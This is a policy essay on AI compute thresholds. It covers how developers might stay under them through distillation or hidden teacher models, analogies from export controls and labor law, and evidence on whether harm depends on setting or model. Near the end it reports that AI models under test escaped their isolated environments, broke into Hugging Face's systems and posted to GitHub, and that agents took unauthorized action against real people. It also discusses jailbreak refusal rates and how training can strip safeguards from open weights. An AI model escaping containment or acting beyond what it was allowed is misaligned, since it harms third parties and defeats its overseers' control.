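Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer, anticipated much of this in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument for policymakers. It contrasts compute thresholds with doctors' thresholds for low birth weight, where good evidence links weight directly to harm. For AI, it splits the link into two steps, from compute to ability and from ability to risk, and questions both.

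Later evidence supports her main point on the first step. According to the primer, better data, better model designs and improvements after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning, can raise ability without a matching increase in training compute. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is consistent with this account, as is the efficiency of Anthropic's recent models.

Her examples of small models that beat large ones are weaker evidence. The primer notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. But compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. The model with fewer parameters would therefore count as the larger one under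 a compute threshold. Aya 23 also came out in 2024, two years after BLOOM, so the comparison shows that methods improve over time, not that compute was a poor way to rank the models of either year.

The primer also said that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, so regulators might overlook near-term risks. This was already wrong for the EU threshold, since Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times that threshold. It became out of date for the American threshold seven months after the primer came out, when Grok 3 passed it. At least in Europe, the worry now is that too many models exceed the thresholds.

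The primer also warned that developers might try to stay below a threshold, and that risk depends on the setting in which people use a model. Both objections could be right even if compute tracked ability perfectly.

### Whether compute still separates the leaders from the rest

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reasonably reply that a first filter only has to separate the top ten models from the thousands of much weaker ones, not rank those ten correctly. At any one time, the differences in compute between the two groups are enormous.

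The reply is easiest to assess using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations using ordinary methods. A second company uses only 7 × 10^25, but its methods are four times as efficient, so its effective compute is 2.8 × 10^26. The second model is probably more capable, yet it falls below the American threshold. If a university group that can run only 10^22 operations has the same fourfold advantage, its effective compute is 4 × 10^22, and the first company's is still 5,000 times as large. Differences in efficiency of this size can change the order of the leading developers, but they can't bring the university group close to them.

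Kumar and Manning provide some support for the defenders' view that the leading group is small. They also forecast how many new models each year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This annual count stays stable while the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing, so a regulator whose threshold rose with the largest run could plan for a fairly steady workload.

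A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run might still miss models that matter. David Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. If the largest run is that size, the relative threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, the same as the fixed American one, and would also miss some frontier Claude models that stay below that figure. If the largest run took only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and might include some of them. Outsiders can't tell which size is right without figures from the companies.

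A regulator could respond by covering every model within a factor of a hundred of the largest run. Kumar and Manning's data suggest that lowering the threshold from a tenth to a hundredth of the largest run would only roughly double the number of models covered, to about 30 a year, or somewhat more because the database misses many smaller models. They find that each tenfold size band receives roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band contains about the same number of models. With the largest run at 10^27, the threshold would be 10^25, the figure in the EU Act and in Anthropic's draft bill.

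The defenders' reply therefore supports using a compute threshold to exempt small developers more strongly than using one to identify every leading model. Even the exemption becomes less safe over time. If efficiency triples each year, a developer limited to 10^24 operations would need about four years to match the capabilities that once took 10^26, and one limited to 10^22 would need more than eight. Distillation from a stronger model could shorten both periods considerably.

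## Whether developers design around the line

A developer can end up below a compute threshold without trying to. If better methods let it train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, the American state laws no longer cover that model. Such an unintended drop is drift, as opposed to avoidance, in which the developer uses less compute, or counts it in a way that gives a lower total, because of the law.

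Drift and deliberate avoidance can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. Lawmakers can deal with drift by moving the threshold from time to time. If developers are deliberately staying just below the threshold, they will stay just below the new one too, so lawmakers have to change what it measures or how much depends on it. Unlike drift, avoidance also tends to leave too many models just under the threshold and too few just over it, a pattern economists call bunching.

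### Ways to train with less counted compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to get a capable model with less training compute. Most reuse an existing model.

| Technique | What the developer does | Savings that Pistillo and Villalobos report |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher" | 60% less compute for the same performance in one set of tests; they assume up to 90% |
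| Kickstarting | Has a trained agent demonstrate tasks to a new one, which may go on to surpass it | About 10 times fewer training steps |
| Reincarnation | Uses an earlier agent's learning to speed up a new agent's reinforcement learning | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |
| Expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20–76% |

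The 90% figure for distillation, a tenfold saving, is less reliable than the others. It rests partly on examples of student models with about a tenth of their teachers' parameters, which show that a student can be small but not that it is as capable as its teacher. The 60% figure, a 2.5-fold saving, is the better guide because it compares models of equal performance.

The difference matters for the American threshold of 10^26 operations. With a saving of 2.5 times, a developer could train a model that would otherwise take 2 × 10^26 operations with 8 × 10^25, and so avoid exceeding the threshold. With a tenfold saving, it could do the same for any model up to 10^27, which is where David Sacks puts today's leading models.

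The expansion figures come from models far smaller than any near a legal threshold. The 76% saving was for a small image model, and the same method saved about 60% on a small language model. Suppose a developer wants an ability that normally takes 2 × 10^25 operations. It would need to save at least half of them to avoid exceeding the EU threshold. A 20% saving leaves the total too high, at 1.6 × 10^25, while a 76% saving reduces it to 4.8 × 10^24.

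Pistillo and Villalobos also worry about an "incognito" teacher. A developer could train a huge model, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below the threshold. This tactic would work best where regulators look only at models on the market.

Developers may have two other ways to avoid crossing a compute threshold. They could use more computation when the model answers, which no enacted threshold counts, or heavily fine-tune a model that starts out below the threshold. President Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted, but the EU and the American states with thresholds now count it when the original developer does it.

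### What the EU counts

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines answer many of these questions, although they are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A developer must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

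Under the guidelines, a developer that merges several models or starts a new model from an old one must add the compute that went into the existing weights, so it can't present an expanded model as two small training runs. But expansion also reduces the total compute actually used, and the guidelines make no adjustment for that.

They are more lenient about distillation. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model, but must count the compute the teacher uses to generate training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

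Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters learned from 25 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^25 operations. It then writes 3 trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes:

2 × (500 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

A student with 100 billion parameters trains on 12 trillion tokens, including those 3 trillion:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

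The student's total is 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. If the teacher generated only 2 trillion tokens and the developer used ordinary text for the rest, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Publishing the generated data would reduce the total to 7.2 × 10^24 without changing the student, though competitors could then use the data too. None of these totals includes the teacher's 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

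The developer might still not avoid the classification, because the Commission counts everything derived from one large pre-training run as one model. Its guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they don't settle where the boundary lies. A student that starts from a trimmed copy of the teacher's weights could count as a version of the teacher and so share its classification. The student in the example has a large training run of its own, so it looks more like a new model.

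Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the "provider" of the modified model, with the developer's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the new one is too, and the firm must notify the Commission. A firm that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

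The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications so far meet the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would set it at 15%, less than half the Commission's figure. They calculate that 14.4% more training compute lowers a language model's loss by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably tell from noise.

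The one-third rule, applied mechanically, leaves a small gap. If one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But the second firm has added only 31% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider, and the first firm's own model is still below the threshold, so neither firm would have the systemic-risk duties. The gap exists only for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could close it in a particular case, since it calls the one-third figure only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly.

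### New York's clause on distilled models

The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act addressed distillation directly. It defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the definition included distilled models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

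The amendments signed on March 27, 2026 removed the clause and replaced the definition with California's almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memo on the original bill, Governor Hochul gave a general reason for amending it, objecting that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

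The distillation clause did have a problem of that kind. The New York State Senate's original text defined distillation as any supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A start-up that trained on a rival's answers would have needed to know whether the rival's model had used more than 10^26 operations, which the rival probably kept secret. Web pages also contain a lot of text written by chatbots, so a developer might not know which models' output it had trained on. Someone would also have had to decide what "similar" meant.

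These problems are much smaller when one company owns both models, because it knows how it trained the teacher and what the student learned from it. A clause limited to a developer's own teachers would have covered the incognito teacher and exempted the start-up. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a broader rule that would cover the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer has released the teacher. They also suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. If most developers now train partly on the outputs of other models, most would face the lower threshold.

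The amended act still covers part of the incognito scheme. Under the New York State Senate's final text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. A large developer must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. But the developer doesn't need a transparency report to sell the student model, which is the one the public will use.

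Congress may also leave distillation out of its definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as New York's final text and does not mention distillation. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if developers began releasing powerful distilled models just below 10^26 operations.

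### Whether any developer has done it

None of the public evidence cited so far shows that a developer has sized a model to avoid a law. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but name none that has done it to avoid a law. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations is consistent with avoidance, but the company credits better algorithms. It has also recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, which a company trying to avoid regulation by staying below 10^26 would have little reason to do.

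This is weak evidence that avoidance is rare, because avoidance would be very hard to detect. Developers keep their compute figures secret, and an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of three. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could then appear anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26. Errors that large would hide any bunching below 10^26. There are also few models to count. The laws are new as well. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so developers have planned few large training runs since they took effect.

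Other fields have had thresholds for longer, and outsiders can measure what firms did in response.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest case involves the chips that developers train on. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800, A800*.

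Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so the company made versions for China called the A800 and H800. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes the A800 as essentially an A100 with a slower interconnect. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that Nvidia and other companies left peak processing performance unchanged in their chips for China. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the interconnect, which was a smaller sacrifice than reducing processing performance.

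This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. A spokesperson told AI Business that the A800 "always meets the U.S. government's clear test for reduced export control". But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, believed such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect speed from the rule and added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). A chip that exceeded either limit now came under the rule. Officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

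Under the new thresholds, according to CSET, a data-center chip needs a full license for China if its performance score is at least 4,800, or if the score is at least 1,600 and the density at least 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) points out that the A100's density is 6.04, so the bureau set the density threshold just below that of a chip it already wanted to stop. Exporters of chips in a second zone below the full restriction must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

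Suppose a data-center chip has a score of 4,700 and an area of 600 square millimeters. Its density is 4,700 ÷ 600 = 7.8, so it needs a license. Spreading the same circuits over 800 square millimeters lowers the density to 5.9, just under the limit, but the chip then falls into the notification zone. Leaving that zone with the same performance requires a density below 1.6, and therefore more than 2,900 square millimeters of silicon. Nvidia could avoid the old rule by slowing down one feature, but avoiding the new one requires accepting much lower performance or building a far larger chip.

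The bureau also had to accept a more over-inclusive rule. CSET found that the new rule covered many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-center chips that nobody needs for training frontier models. The bureau treated gaming chips more lightly if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers. Closing a loophole in a numerical rule thus led officials to consider a chip's intended use.

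### French firms and Japanese cars

In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at exactly 50. American firms, which did not face these laws, showed no such bulge.

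Firm sizes normally follow a smooth curve called a power law, with many small firms and steadily fewer large ones. From the departures from that curve, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. In their model, the tax applies to the whole workforce once a firm passes 49 employees. Hiring a fiftieth employee therefore adds one wage plus 2.3% of fifty wages, which is another 1.15 wages, so that hire costs more than twice the normal amount. A firm that would do only slightly better with 55 people has good reason to stop at 49.

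They estimate the total cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those figures, unlike the bulge itself, depend heavily on their model of the labor market, and they include the cost of complying with the duties as well as avoiding them.

Japanese fuel standards show how avoidance can work against the purpose of a rule. The standards set a fuel economy target that drops in steps as a car gets heavier, so adding a little weight could move a car into an easier category. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested whether carmakers did this by looking for cars bunched at the steps. According to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, they estimated that carmakers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese vehicles. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more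 damage in crashes. In an earlier version of the study, Ito and Sallee (2014) put the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year.

They also compared the weight-based system with a flat standard, which sets the same target for every car. A flat standard gives carmakers no reason to add weight, but it is expensive for those that make large cars. If carmakers that beat the standard can sell credits to those that miss it, the cost falls to about half that of the weight-based system. A uniform rule therefore has an advantage here, since nobody can escape it by changing category. The AI equivalent would give every developer the same duties whatever its compute, but that would remove the protection for small developers that a threshold exists to provide.

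The three cases also differ in how much harm the avoidance did. A French firm that stops at 49 employees really is smaller. The A800 was nearly as useful for training as the chip it replaced, and the Japanese cars became worse on the measure the government cared about. A developer that avoids a compute threshold by training a weaker model is like the French firm, because society loses a better model but no dangerous model goes unregulated. If the developer instead distills an equally capable model, the case is much closer to the A800.

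### What makes a threshold easy to game

In all of these cases, avoidance pays when

cost of the duties > value lost by staying under the threshold + cost of the workaround

A firm has a stronger incentive to stay below a threshold when crossing it would sharply increase its duties and when adjusting to stay below it costs little. The firm can act on that incentive only if it controls the quantity being measured.

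With training compute thresholds, how much a developer's burden jumps at the line depends on the law and the developer. Nvidia stood to lose most of its sales of advanced chips to a huge market. By contrast, a small developer that crosses 10^26 operations in California has to publish a report on its model and notify the state of serious incidents, duties that hardly justify crippling a product. Large developers have more duties, but much of the work is done only once. A company that already has a safety framework for one frontier model can apply it to the next, so it has the most reason to stay below the threshold before it first crosses it. Illinois will increase the burden on large developers in 2028, when its yearly audits begin.

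The EU's duties increase more sharply at its threshold. Developers of models just below 10^25 FLOP have mainly documentation and copyright duties, while developers of models just above it have all the systemic-risk duties as well. The Commission could make the increase more gradual with something like the chip rule's notification zone. Developers of models between, say, 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP might only have to report that the models exist. Officials could also use these reports to identify models to consider for designation.

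Simply using less compute is cheap close to the threshold and very expensive far from it. Pistillo and Villalobos's fine-tuning calculation uses a scaling law in which loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15. If a developer cuts its compute from the planned amount to a smaller one, its loss therefore rises by a factor of:

(planned compute ÷ actual compute)^0.15

A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations but stops at 9.9 × 10^24 ends up with a loss about 3% higher. If it had planned to use 10^26, stopping at the same point would make its loss about 41% higher, and no company competing for the lead would accept that to avoid paperwork. Simply using less compute should therefore tempt mainly developers who would otherwise have landed slightly above the threshold, much like the French firms that would otherwise have had 55 employees.

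Distillation widens that range. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, a developer that planned to use up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP can stay within the EU threshold with little loss of ability. The developer may want a smaller model anyway, because it costs less to run. When the commercial and legal incentives favor the same choice, even the developer's own staff might struggle to say whether a particular model fell below the threshold for commercial reasons or to avoid the rule.

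Training compute's greatest weakness as a measure is that the developer controls it. A customs officer can test a chip and a buyer can weigh a car, but neither could determine a model's training compute by inspecting the finished model. The developer keeps the records, and the Commission lets it choose the estimation method. Given the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between the two standard methods, the same model could be estimated at 8.5 × 10^24 by one and 1.2 × 10^25 by the other. The developer could then choose the lower figure without lying, although it would have to document its assumptions.

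Lawmakers can reduce this control by adding a measure that is harder to adjust, as the chip rule did with area. For AI developers, that measure could be revenue or total research spending. A company that distills a frontier model into one below the threshold still has the same revenue, and its research spending still includes the cost of training the frontier model.

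## Whether one model's risk changes with its setting

Better measures of compute or company size help only with dangers that stay with a model wherever people use it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm depends mainly on use, even a perfectly measured threshold would put the wrong duties on many models. Researchers can test their claim by comparing how much results change when the same model is used in different settings and when different models are used in the same setting. Good comparisons are rare, but medicine and cybersecurity have some.

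### Medical advice with a person in between

In a randomized trial called *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

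When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Users left out symptoms that the model needed, and some didn't follow a correct suggestion when they got one. These problems explain the results for naming conditions, where the gap was at least 60 percentage points, better than the results for choosing an action, where it was about 12. The models chose the wrong action in nearly 44% of cases even with the full description, so much of the failure to choose the right action came from the models themselves.

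Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do. A developer could therefore run both tests competently, publish good results and still miss the problem. Health authorities might miss it too. The heise online article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that they are considering chatbots as patients' first point of contact because the models do so well on medical exams.

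The participants were imagining the symptoms, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks more questions before answering might lose less performance in conversation with users, but a developer would need another trial with real users to find out how much less.

### One sepsis product in several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model in 2018 that warns doctors which patients are likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

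Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. When researchers tested it on patients at the University of Michigan in 2021, the AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other prediction tools also generally did worse in outside tests than Epic had reported, and that their results varied widely.

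The move to new hospitals probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest two other causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, though doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Evaluators also used different definitions of sepsis.

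Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found that it beat the first version at every one. Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were also close to what the hospitals measured. But the hospitals still differed a lot:

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Score cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
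|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

If a regulator told every hospital to send an alert at a score of 35, MetroHealth would catch about 60% of its sepsis cases and Emory slightly more. Michigan would catch a smaller share, since it has to lower the cutoff to 14 to reach 60%.

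MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet its alerts were right less often than Oregon's. This is because sepsis is rarer there. If a model catches a share s of the sepsis cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other visits, and a share p of all visits involve sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is:

s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The researchers set s, the share of sepsis visits flagged, at 60% at every hospital. MetroHealth wrongly flagged only 4% of the other visits, compared with 12% at Oregon. But sepsis was less common at MetroHealth, so the share of alerts that are right works out to about 22% there and 25% at Oregon. (Rounding explains the small differences from the table.) If Oregon had MetroHealth's error rates but kept its own patients, about half of its alerts would be right. So a product can have a lower false alarm rate at one hospital than at another even though its alerts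 there are less likely to be right.

The second version was not strictly the same model at all four sites, because each health system first trained it further on its own past patients. The first version gives a cleaner comparison. It kept running silently at the same sites, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The hospital's routines also affect how well the product works. In a patient's first hour, the second version can't give a reliable score until the laboratory has run a blood count. About 10% of Emory's sepsis cases fell within that period, compared with 30% of Michigan's. A hospital might make the product more useful by speeding up its laboratory, which Epic can't do for it.

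Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the product on its own patients. They didn't study whether the alerts save lives.

### A cyber test in one setting

In its latest cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead kept the setting fixed and varied the model. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no way in built on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

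All three models were given the same network and goal, so the difference in results came from the models. This is strong evidence that the newer ones are more capable, but much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against a real company.

The setting helped the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect public deployment. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network had automated protection software but no security team to respond to an attack. It also reports that the goal was narrow and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

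Other differences could make the test an underestimate. AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model might have improved the results. The test network also had none of the old, neglected systems that many companies keep running, so some real networks may be easier to break into.

A hospital's security chief therefore can't treat the result of 12 out of 12 as the probability that an attack on the hospital would succeed. The result still justified a general warning, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

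What these models will do also depends on the customer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with looser cyber limits that OpenAI offered to vetted defenders. OpenAI also has Astra refuse more kinds of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. A compute threshold doesn't distinguish between these users.

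### Hosted models and open weights

Those controls depend on the developer running the model itself and giving customers access only through an interface. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer lets anyone download the weights (the trained parameters), it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model.

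Take the ability to ban users. On a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone with ten tries would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

If the company closed the account after three tries, the probability would fall to about 0.23. This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a banned user can open another account. Nobody can limit attempts this way when the model runs on the user's own machine.

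Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves some protection in the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it. Ansari finds that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls on the model's platform can persist. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. AISI found this effective for open protein models, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

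Open weights can also reduce some risks. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient data to the developer. It also knows it is still using the model it tested, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change or retire it. This matters a great deal if each hospital has to validate a product on its own patients. Publishing the weights can therefore make a model safer for a careful hospital to use, even though it can also make the model more dangerous if an attacker uses it.

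Open models are also catching up with hosted models in cyber ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly 6 to 10 months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so an open model would match it between March and June 2027 if the newer gap held. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

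Regulators therefore have reason to test hosted and open models differently. They can fairly judge a hosted model's risk to the public with its safeguards working, as long as they also check how hard the safeguards are to bypass. For an open model, a test without safeguards is more realistic, since someone will probably remove them. AISI's result overstates what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra today, but it would be a much better guide if OpenAI published the weights, even though the model's training compute would be the same.

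### Risk before there is a customer

Some dangers arise before a developer releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the company's first account, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later attributed the incident mainly to a research model the company had not intended to release.

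Rules that apply only to customer use would not have covered this incident, because the research model had no customers. It wasn't a hiring tool or a medical device, and no deployer had taken on duties for it. Hugging Face was a victim and had no say in how OpenAI tested its models.

Lawmakers could extend a use-based law by treating internal testing as a use. That would be sensible, but the duties would fall on the developer and would have to depend largely on what the model could do, so the result would be close to a model-level rule. Ansari cites research finding that the EU AI Act already applies to systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply when the model is running.

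A compute threshold would not necessarily have covered the incident either. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no compute figure. California considered the incident to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold. In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California's Government Operations Agency recommended independent testing during training and development, which could cover a model that never goes on sale.

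The setting mattered here too, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests. It has since restricted internet access, built more isolated test environments and strengthened its monitoring. But these conditions were in OpenAI's own laboratory, so no hospital, bank or employer could have changed them.

Other cases suggest the incident wasn't a one-off. Axios reports that OpenAI had paused another pre-release model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber tests. AISI is neither the developer nor an ordinary customer, so a law that covered only developers and customers would miss some dangerous testing.

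Thieves can also target a model before its release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's safety framework for the ability to attack well-defended systems. Anyone who stole the weights at that point could have used the model without OpenAI's monitoring or account limits.

### Harms that follow the setting and harms that follow the model

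A harm varies mostly with setting if moving the same model changes the outcome more than replacing the model would. It varies mostly with capability if the reverse is true. The evidence places four examples roughly as follows:

| Harm | Same model, different setting | Same setting, different model | Varies mostly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor medical advice to the public | Relevant condition named in 94.9% of cases by models alone, under 34.5% by their users | None of three models helped users do better than the control group | Setting |
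| Missed sepsis and false alarms | First version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four sites | Second version did better at every site | Setting, but the model also matters |
| Break-in to a company network | AISI has not published a matching test with safeguards on and active defenders | One model always failed; two newer ones succeeded in every completed run | Capability |
| Unauthorized attacks during testing | Reduced safeguards contributed, but nobody has measured by how much | GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations | Capability, and the model's tendencies |

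The two capability entries are less certain, because the evidence for them comes mainly from changing the model. Safeguards and good defenders might matter as much. The last example also depends on what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to attack, and that tendency is a property of the model separate from its skill.

For break-ins, though, a single test can clear a model for many settings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy with its safeguards off and no security team working against it. It would almost certainly fail there too with safeguards on and a team responding. A regulator can therefore test under conditions that favor the attacker, including generous budgets and good tools. If the model still fails, most ordinary customers don't need to repeat the test. If it succeeds, the regulator knows that the model needs controls but not how dangerous it is in each setting.

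No equivalent test can clear a medical product for every hospital, because hospitals can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. Epic's model had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts at MetroHealth were correct. Neither hospital could have used good results from the other to choose a cutoff score or predict how many false alarms it would get.

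## What the same duty does in different sectors and firms

A law can require everyone who builds or uses medical products to carry out the same kind of check, even though no single test can clear a product for every hospital. New York City has imposed this kind of duty on employers since July 2023, and the EU plans to impose it in fields as different as lending and medicine.

### New York's bias audits

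New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

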